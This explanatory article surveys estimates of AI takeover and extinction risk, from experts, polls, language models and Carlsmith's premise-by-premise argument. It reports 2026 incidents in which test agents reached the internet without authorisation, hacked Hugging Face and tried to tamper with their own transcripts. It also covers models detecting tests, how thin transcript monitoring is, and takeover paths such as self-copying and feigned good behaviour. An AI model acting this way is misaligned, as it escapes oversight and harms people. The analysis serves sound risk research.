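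The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied to similar accusations that he would give up all his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers instead tone down in public what they fear in private. Both biases could exist in different people, and nobody knows how much to correct for either.

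### Higher figures, with and without conditions

Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a much higher figure. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. A Russian-language news report, Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, relays his account of how he reached that number. Some years ago he concluded that the risk was between 10 and 90 percent and that he couldn't narrow it further, and he later decided that the honest thing to do was to take the middle. His 50 percent therefore mostly reflects ignorance, and it depends on where the range starts and ends, since a range of 0 to 60 percent would have given 30.

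Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, told a summit in New Delhi on 23 October that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years. He qualified the estimate by saying, "It depends on what we do next" (EconoTimes, *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, 2026).

Christiano now mostly describes the risk in words instead of numbers. In September, just after he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The statement, which Raj quotes at length in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, contains no percentage. Two months later, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". By takeover he means that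 AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as someone taking on the US military. He counts this as a takeover even if people survive.

He also said that no quantitative model or set of past cases can show whether this is a 10 percent event or a 50 percent event. But he did say that if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, a takeover is like a coin flip. He expects people to be more careful than that, so he hopes the real chance is much lower, but he still considers it exceptionally high.

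Christiano's earlier estimate of the chance of takeover if nobody tried to prevent it was also roughly 50%, so his worst-case figure has barely changed. The timing does seem to have changed, since he now sees a meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months.

Two other remarks from the same month are easy to misread. Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This doesn't require a probability above 50 percent, only one higher than that of any other single cause, such as heart disease or cancer. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel summarising Christiano's view as a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. That is the chance that such a system exists, not that it would try to take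 over.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, is at the top of the range. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he rejects polite percentages. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. This claim is conditional, so a reader who was fully convinced by it but saw a 40 percent chance that governments would prevent such AI from ever being built that way should put the overall risk at 60 percent.

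Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has described the current path as "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to the same article. He was surely not estimating the risk at 17 percent, the odds with one bullet in six chambers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published an essay calling for slower development. One of his worries was that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. That would be a disaster, but it falls well short of lasting control over humanity. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* replied that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

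### The sceptics

People who think the danger is remote often criticize the scenario, or giving odds at all, without offering low odds of their own. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but calls Coxon's picture of the companies disconcerting and plausible. According to *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, Marcus sees serious risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term.

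The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He accepts that AI systems can already improve some of their own components, but sees nothing close to a process that would continue without people. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be increased without limit. Alexander quotes him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* in order to rebut him.

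Talking Points Memo compares trading personal percentages to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory, arguing that the people doing it have no framework for assigning such probabilities. Anyone who takes that view has a good reason never to publish a number, so a collection of published percentages will lean high because it leaves these skeptics out.

People can also stay silent for other reasons. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, admits that he avoided the subject for a long time, partly because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow if the arguments convinced him. He now thinks his old objections were the kind that make better-informed people roll their eyes. He is still too uncertain to argue for any position, but mentions that some circles do not consider a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years an extreme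 view.

| Speaker | Date | Event and conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (with Soares) | 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Treated as near certain |
| Irving | 3 October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast and easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
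| Turner | 23 October 2026 | AI kills humanity within ten years | One in three |
| Hubinger | 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Nanda | September 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | At least 10% |
| Hinton | 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Marcus | Autumn 2026 | Humanity dies out in the near term | No credible scenario |
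| Klainerman | October 2026 | AI soon kills everyone | Prediction is "irresponsible" |

### What the public thinks

Pollsters survey samples of the public but rarely ask for probabilities. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, while the warnings were still in the news. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

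Those three groups add up to 63 percent, so the middle respondent chose "moderate". Any numerical estimate based on these answers depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to each one. If "moderate" means 10 percent, "significant" means 30, "almost certain" means 95, and everyone else would say 1, the public's mean estimate is 25 percent and the median is 10. If "moderate" means 40 and "significant" means 70, the mean is 41 percent and the median is 40. The margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, since it only measures chance variation in who was sampled.

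Words like "risk" also mix how probable something is with how bad it would be. Most people would ignore a 1 percent chance of rain but refuse to board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. So one respondent could choose "significant" because they think destruction is fairly probable, and another because even a tiny chance of it seems intolerable. Some people use "likely" for anything above 50 percent, and others for anything that wouldn't surprise them. Even people who study AI risk describe similar probabilities differently. The organisers of the Harvard event labelled 5 to 20 percent "unlikely", while Nanda considers 10 percent ridiculously high.

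The poll is more useful for comparing groups who answered the same question. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that equal shares of Trump and Harris voters, 17 percent each, chose "almost certain", but 26 percent of Harris voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17 percent of Trump voters. About half of all respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

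CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a second poll that month, which found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This is much weaker than expecting a takeover. Someone with this worry might only fear more attacks like the one in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative.

Older polls asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters polled by YouGov agreed, as did about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. These answers are weak evidence of how likely respondents thought extinction was, since a person who puts the risk at half a percent might still think it deserves as much attention as nuclear war.

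### An audience before and after

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which gives the figures for those two polls, mainly studies how much one evening can change people's estimates. On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the case in his book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 filled in the same survey before and after.

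Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, even though 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it, though these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. After about an hour, the newcomers were also more confident in their answers.

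The study shows that a persuasive talk can shift the answers of people who chose to attend it. But it had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in anonymous answers. Soares and the moderator also wrote the study. A rise doesn't show that the new estimates are better, because it could happen whether the audience learned something true about AI or heard one side from a skilled advocate.

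### Asking the models

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers and averaged the five runs. He reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 10.2 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

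The models' answers varied much less than those AI researchers gave in 2023. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent for the models and from 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. These figures slightly understate the models' spread, because each model's answer is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered only once. Based on the variation between runs, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

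Kauk doesn't treat this as 241 independent judgments. Language models learn from what people have written, including published surveys of experts, and the question itself may have been in their training data. 18 percent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A model's output is also not a belief, and developers train models to answer sensitive questions in a measured way, which could push the answers towards a moderate number.

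Averaging the answers of 241 AI models may add little reliability if the models tend to make the same errors. If every pair of n estimates has a correlation of c between their errors, the average is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably high because the models share training data.

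Some of the variation is harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed the best guess but raised the upper end of the models' uncertainty range by a few points. More capable models may assess AI's abilities more accurately, or they may just have retained more of the literature on AI risk. Price is also only a rough measure of capability. To help distinguish these explanations, Kauk suggests training a model without published estimates and checking whether it still answers 10 percent.

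## The argument for takeover, premise by premise, and the case for a figure below 10 percent

Most of the people quoted so far gave a number without showing how they reached it. Joseph Carlsmith, by contrast, assigned a probability to each of the six premises in his 2021 argument, so readers who think his total is too high or too low can work out which premise they disagree with.

### Six premises and their product

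Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives. Their model of the world is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people.

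The forecasting company Good Judgment later had superforecasters review the report and estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith gives the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each figure below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
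| Feasibility | Developers can build APS systems at a price they can afford | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 25% |
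| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | | About 5% | 1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Without the last premise the product is 5.4 percent, which is roughly his implied probability of an AI takeover. He would add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise. He also holds the numbers loosely. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ran from about 0.1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

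In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He had noticed that 5 percent overall and 65 percent for feasibility implied a risk of only about 8 percent if APS systems do arrive. In a later essay, he explains that he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing machines that outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he decided to trust that reaction in advance. With feasibility still at 65 percent, the new total implies a risk of more than 15 percent once such systems are possible.

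A prediction about one's own future fear is weak evidence. Carlsmith himself gives the example of people with a phobia of flying, who know they will overestimate the chance of a crash once on board and shouldn't adjust their estimate beforehand. But dividing the total by the probability of feasibility is a useful check for anyone whose figure is low mainly because the danger feels far away.

The superforecasters' total is a fifth of Carlsmith's original one, yet they were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises. Multiplying their figures gives a 42 percent chance that APS systems are feasible, that developers have strong reasons to build them, and that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones, compared with 21 percent on Carlsmith's figures. If all three premises hold, the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent on Carlsmith's figures and 0.5 percent on theirs.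 So they disagree almost entirely about what happens once developers have good reason to build systems that they can't reliably make safe.

### Building the systems

Progress since 2021 supports a higher value for feasibility. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best AI systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, while the best systems now can complete tasks that take hours to days. Some tentative extrapolations predict that AI systems will complete months-long projects by mid-2028, 42 years before Carlsmith's deadline.

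The best reason for a lower value is that an AI could complete long tasks without outperforming the best humans at them. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and models with high benchmark scores don't always make people more productive. The superforecasters also gave only a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070, half the chance they gave APS systems. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith isn't sure they differ enough to explain such a large gap.

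On incentives, Carlsmith's main doubt was whether companies would need systems that plan, since they might get the same work from collections of specialised tools that don't plan or understand much about the wider world. This doubt was reasonable in 2021, but the leading companies have since chosen agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic also found that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Competing companies know they could save much of that time by letting their agents proceed without asking.

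A takeover would require only enough planning agents in places that matter, even if specialised tools still do most of the work in other industries.

Someone who raises both feasibility and incentives to 95 percent and accepts the rest of Carlsmith's original figures gets an overall probability of 8.9 percent. So a person can be nearly certain that very capable AI agents are coming and still end up below 10 percent, without being especially optimistic about anything else.

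### Alignment, and the incidents of 2026

Carlsmith's premise about alignment is that safe AI systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look good enough to use. This could be true even if safe systems are possible to build. A system counts as unsafe only if it would seek power in situations it actually encounters. A system with bad goals might never do so if its developers limit what it can do and watch it closely.

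There are decent reasons for a figure below 40 percent. Training strongly against any power-seeking that developers can observe may help a lot. Liability, regulation and fear for their own safety give companies reasons not to release a system they don't trust, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but Carlsmith calls this a fairly specific behaviour. The system has to care about being deployed, benefit enough from deployment to make pretending worthwhile, and avoid getting caught by people who are looking for it.

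The best reason for a higher figure is that developers select systems for how they behave on tests, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives behind that behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, says the danger also requires some AI systems to know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. That condition now looks close to met. Pistillo and colleagues cite several studies in which models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. They also report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

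People also check very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

The incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence so far. In the best-known case, OpenAI assigned about 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity. Pistillo and colleagues report a series of incidents that year involving all the leading AI companies, including attempts to hack government websites and other firms.

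While working on their tasks, the agents sought access, information and concealment without being asked to. These are useful for many tasks, so the behaviour is roughly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Before 2026, a sceptic could fairly object that the evidence for the theory came mostly from thought experiments and artificial tests. The incidents also support the premise about alignment difficulty as Carlsmith words it, because they involved systems that seemed good enough to run by the hundred inside the companies that made them.

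The incidents are much weaker evidence about lasting control. An agent that breaks the rules to complete a test may have no use for its stolen access once the test is over, and we can explain all of these accounts without assuming that any agent had goals beyond its task. People also stopped the agents. Pistillo and colleagues classify the incidents as "bounded" loss of control, which could do great damage but which people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. They treat "strict" loss of control as a separate category. Containing the agents of 2026 doesn't show that people could contain far more capable ones, but the incidents should still change a person's figure for alignment difficulty far more than their figure for disempowerment.

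With feasibility and incentives at 95 percent, raising alignment difficulty from 40 to 70 percent increases Carlsmith's total from 8.9 to 15.6 percent. Someone who accepts those changes but still estimates a total below 10 percent has to argue that high-impact failure, disempowerment or catastrophe is less likely than Carlsmith thought. The superforecasters did argue this, and with their figures for those three premises, the total would be about 0.3 percent.

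### From damage to lasting control

A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but far less than the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States by one estimate. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and thinks they might frighten companies and governments into fixing the problem. Misaligned systems might also have short-term goals or limited abilities. But some developers are much less cautious than others, and if they get ahead by using risky systems, the rest will feel pressure to follow. Carlsmith compares the prospects for international cooperation to its record on climate change.

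The response to the 2026 incidents doesn't settle which of these forces is stronger. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, so at least one company handed much more of its work to AI during a year with several incidents. But Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the general direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model.

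The gap is widest over disempowerment, to which Carlsmith gave 40 percent and the superforecasters gave 5 percent. Even a very destructive AI system would still be far from controlling everyone permanently. It would need money, computers and people or robots to do physical work, and it would need laboratories and experiments to develop new weapons or manufacturing methods. People would be trying to stop it, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Humans have also held back from technologies before. After a few well-publicised nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built much less nuclear power, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

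The reply is that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but a misaligned AI system could also actively resist efforts to contain it. A system that plans ahead would have reasons to copy itself, recruit people by paying or deceiving them, and behave well until open resistance was likely to succeed. If it behaved well until then, there might be no useful warning. Carlsmith also worries about what he calls the alignment tax, the extra resources or loss of performance involved in making a system safe. If the tax is high, people who defend themselves with safe AI systems may be weaker than the systems they are defending against.

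On these considerations alone, 5 percent seems low for a world in which AI systems seeking power have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, since earlier safeguards would have failed. But 40 percent requires a lot of pessimism about how people behave in an emergency.

The last premise is mostly a question of ethics. Carlsmith doubts that the AIs in charge would build a good future, though someone might expect them to, perhaps because very intelligent minds tend to converge on similar values. He gives no special weight to the superforecasters' 40 percent because being good at forecasting doesn't make someone good at philosophy. Choosing 40 or 95 percent for this premise doesn't change the probability of takeover itself.

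### The case for a low total

A person can think each premise is likely and still reach a low total. Someone who gives each of the six a 65 percent chance gets 0.65^6, or 7.5 percent. Carlsmith himself is somewhat uneasy about the scenario, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go". He suspects that such detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often for reasons that nobody had discussed. He adds that most of the people he talks to about it, including his friends and colleagues, already worry about it.

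Institutions may also slow AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, because people, companies and laws adapt slowly to new technology. They also distinguish capability from power, and think that people can stay in control by limiting how much power they give to AI systems. If they are right, there would be plenty of time between the first serious failures and anything irreversible. Chan and colleagues are much more worried, but they accept part of this argument, writing that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for special materials and comply with regulation.

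The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 90 percent of it by November 2026. A hospital may take twenty years to trust a new system, but its caution offers little protection if the dangerous system is running at the company that built it.

Sceptics also point out that no machine has ever taken power from people and no technology has wiped out humanity. This record is weak evidence about what APS systems would do, since none existed during it. It is better evidence about forecasts, because people have often predicted the end of the world on the basis of a long argument and so far have always been wrong. A worried person can reply that the arrival of humans drove many large animals to extinction. Carlsmith points out two problems with that comparison. Chimpanzees are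 much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, and chimpanzees had no say in how humans developed, whereas people do control much of how they build AI.

The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk as low as 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. According to Carlsmith's essay, he has since called even this too generous, and he doubts that anyone is in a position to estimate the risk sensibly. Carlsmith replies that the rules of probability require a person's present credence to equal the average of their possible future ones. If their credence is p and they think there is a chance q that later evidence will raise it to x times p, then q × x × p can't exceed p, so q can be at most 1/x. Someone whose credence is one in five million must therefore think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2 percent.

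The same rule applies to more ordinary figures. Someone who was at 1 percent before the incidents of 2026 and went to 10 percent after them should have thought such evidence at most 10 percent likely. If they had expected AI agents to do something like this eventually, their 1 percent was already too low. Carlsmith warns against applying the rule too strictly, since nobody keeps track of all their possible future opinions, and someone who realises they were wrong should just say so and change their number. The rule is still a good reason to be suspicious of tiny probabilities.

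### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics say Carlsmith's method is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, which is to split an event into many steps, give each a moderate probability, and trust the small product that results. Almost anything can look unlikely this way. For example, adding four premises at 65 percent each would cut a total of 7.5 percent to 1.3 percent, even if they only divided the existing premises more finely.

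Carlsmith names three ways this can happen. People may fail to grasp what the earlier premises would imply if true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100 percent, so each extra premise lowers the overall probability. And the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false.

A simple example shows how much damage failing to take in the earlier premises can do. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. Either AI is very hard to control, and each of three steps towards takeover has a 90 percent chance, or it is easy to control, and each step has a 10 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true would give each step 50 percent when considering it alone, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5 percent. But the correct answer is

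0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365,

or about 37 percent. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, and the later steps become much more likely. A person who forgets this understates the risk by a factor of three.

The superforecasters' answers show a similar gap. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2 percent, but their direct estimate for the whole scenario was 1 percent, about five times as high. This doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the product of a group's medians doesn't have to match the group's median for the whole scenario.

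In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected to the conclusion more than to any one step. Estimating a 5 percent chance of disaster before 2070 means being 95 percent confident that there won't be one, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". The world looked to him like one where such a catastrophe would happen unless something surprising prevented it.

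Another commenter defended the method, saying that good forecasters often use it. In geopolitics, people tend to jump from an early sign to the dramatic ending, such as from a border clash to a war. Asking how likely each step is, given the one before, usually lowers their estimate to a more sensible level. The commenter added that listing many separate routes to a disaster can mislead people just as badly by making their estimate too high, because several vaguely plausible stories may together give them false confidence.

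Carlsmith defends his many premises by saying that some things really do require many conditions, and that a shorter argument can hide them. He tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check because he made his numbers consistent on purpose. A takeover could also happen even if some premise is false. He thinks the most likely cases are those where developers build dangerous systems without strong incentives, for example out of scientific curiosity, or accidentally deploy systems that don't look attractive to deploy. He doubts that such takeovers make up more than half of the risk. If they make up half, his original 5 percent should have been about 10.

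In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares rejects the way the question is set up and argues that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. He gives 85 percent to APS systems being feasible by 2070, 95 percent to alignment being difficult if they are, and 95 percent to catastrophe if both are true, which multiply to about 77 percent. He thinks humanity could fail even if alignment isn't extremely hard, because he expects governments and companies to handle the problem incompetently. He also doesn't expect warnings to help much, because a useful warning requires an AI system capable enough to do shocking damage but not capable enough to win, and he thinks few systems will fall in that range.

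Both ways of multiplying are valid, and someone with consistent probabilities would get the same answer from either. On Carlsmith's list, humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false, whereas Soares thinks that avoiding it requires three things to go right. Researchers have to find a method that works, every important developer has to use it, and it has to keep working as the systems improve. If each of those has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is about 51 percent.

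There won't be just one dangerous system, which gives Soares's picture some support. If fifty systems each had a 1 percent chance of taking over, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 39 percent. But the chances wouldn't be independent, because people would learn from each failed attempt and make the next one harder. Sceptics expect that learning to happen, and Soares mostly doesn't. So the argument about stages depends on how well people would respond to warnings and how much time they would have.

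### How much time people would have

An intelligence explosion would leave very little. Chan and colleagues estimate how fast one might go with a simple model. Let A be the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger research workforce, and the growth rate of A is

growth rate = c × A^(λ − β),

where c is a constant, λ measures how much additional researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

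Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes four and a half months, which is about the current pace for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks.

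This result is fragile. The 90 percent ranges for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of these include values below 1, at which progress would fade instead. The estimates come from years when companies were rapidly buying more computing power, which probably makes the returns to research look higher than they are. The model also leaves out shortages of data and computing power, tasks that AI can't do, and training runs that take three months or more.

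If something like it did happen, though, it would weaken the argument that warnings would prompt a response. A government that took two years to pass a law after an accident would be regulating obsolete systems. Some defences would keep up better than others. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence. With a virus, AI could help to design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to everyone. If AI did the research, people could also lose the expertise they need to notice problems, and a misaligned system might pass its faults on to the models it helps to build.

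Pistillo and colleagues argue that much of this danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. A misaligned agent could already sabotage tests or interfere with training as companies hand more of the work to AI. The leading companies expect AI systems to be developing their successors without human direction or review by 2027 or 2028, though they have an interest in sounding confident about such plans. A slower transition would give safety researchers time to use the same AI systems for their own work, which Chan and colleagues list among the reasons things might turn out better than they fear.

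Rapid progress therefore raises the probabilities of both high-impact failure and disempowerment. Someone who thinks an explosion is likely should find Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment easier to accept, while someone who expects decades of gradual change has good reason to stay nearer to 5 percent.

### An attempt to settle the disagreement

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether sustained discussion could narrow the gap. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. The institute found the 11 worried participants, all experts, through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study and employed Carlsmith.

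The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute asked them to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these had to be answerable by 2030.

At the start of the project, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10 percent. The institute defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or an extreme collapse. By the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Many participants said that the arguments made during the project weren't why they had changed their forecasts.

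Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. They also agreed that very capable AI is probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent.

They disagreed about what would follow. The worried participants expected AI to become far better than humans at everything relevant much sooner than the sceptics did, thought it more likely that AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and had less faith in society's response. The sceptics thought killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. Some added that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would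 still require people.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were generally unpersuaded by theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. The worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years passed without any. But the institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Such a small effect is not very surprising, because if both groups had known of a question that was likely to bring them together, they would probably have been closer already.

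The incidents of 2026 at least resemble the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for. The agents got around their restrictions and tried to hide what they had done, but this falls some way short of showing that an AI system could survive and spread while people tried to shut it down.

The two groups' disagreements on specific questions reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from what tends to happen to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives, and they were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that the worried side may have little choice but to rely on such arguments, because anyone who expects the future to differ from the past has to explain why, and that explanation takes several steps. Another reader agreed that this was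 probably the reason, but replied that it doesn't make the arguments more reliable. In this reader's view, an argument that fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The median sceptic put the chance that AI leads to extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the median worried participant put it at 40 percent. Participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The worried participants' median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

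## How far the numbers can be trusted

At the end of that study, the worried participants' median estimate was about 170 times as high as the sceptics'. At least one group of intelligent, well-informed people was therefore badly wrong, and nobody can yet tell which.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept forecasting as research and don't mind companies using it for their own decisions. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a probability isn't enough unless the forecaster can explain where it came from.

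### Past cases, theories and track records

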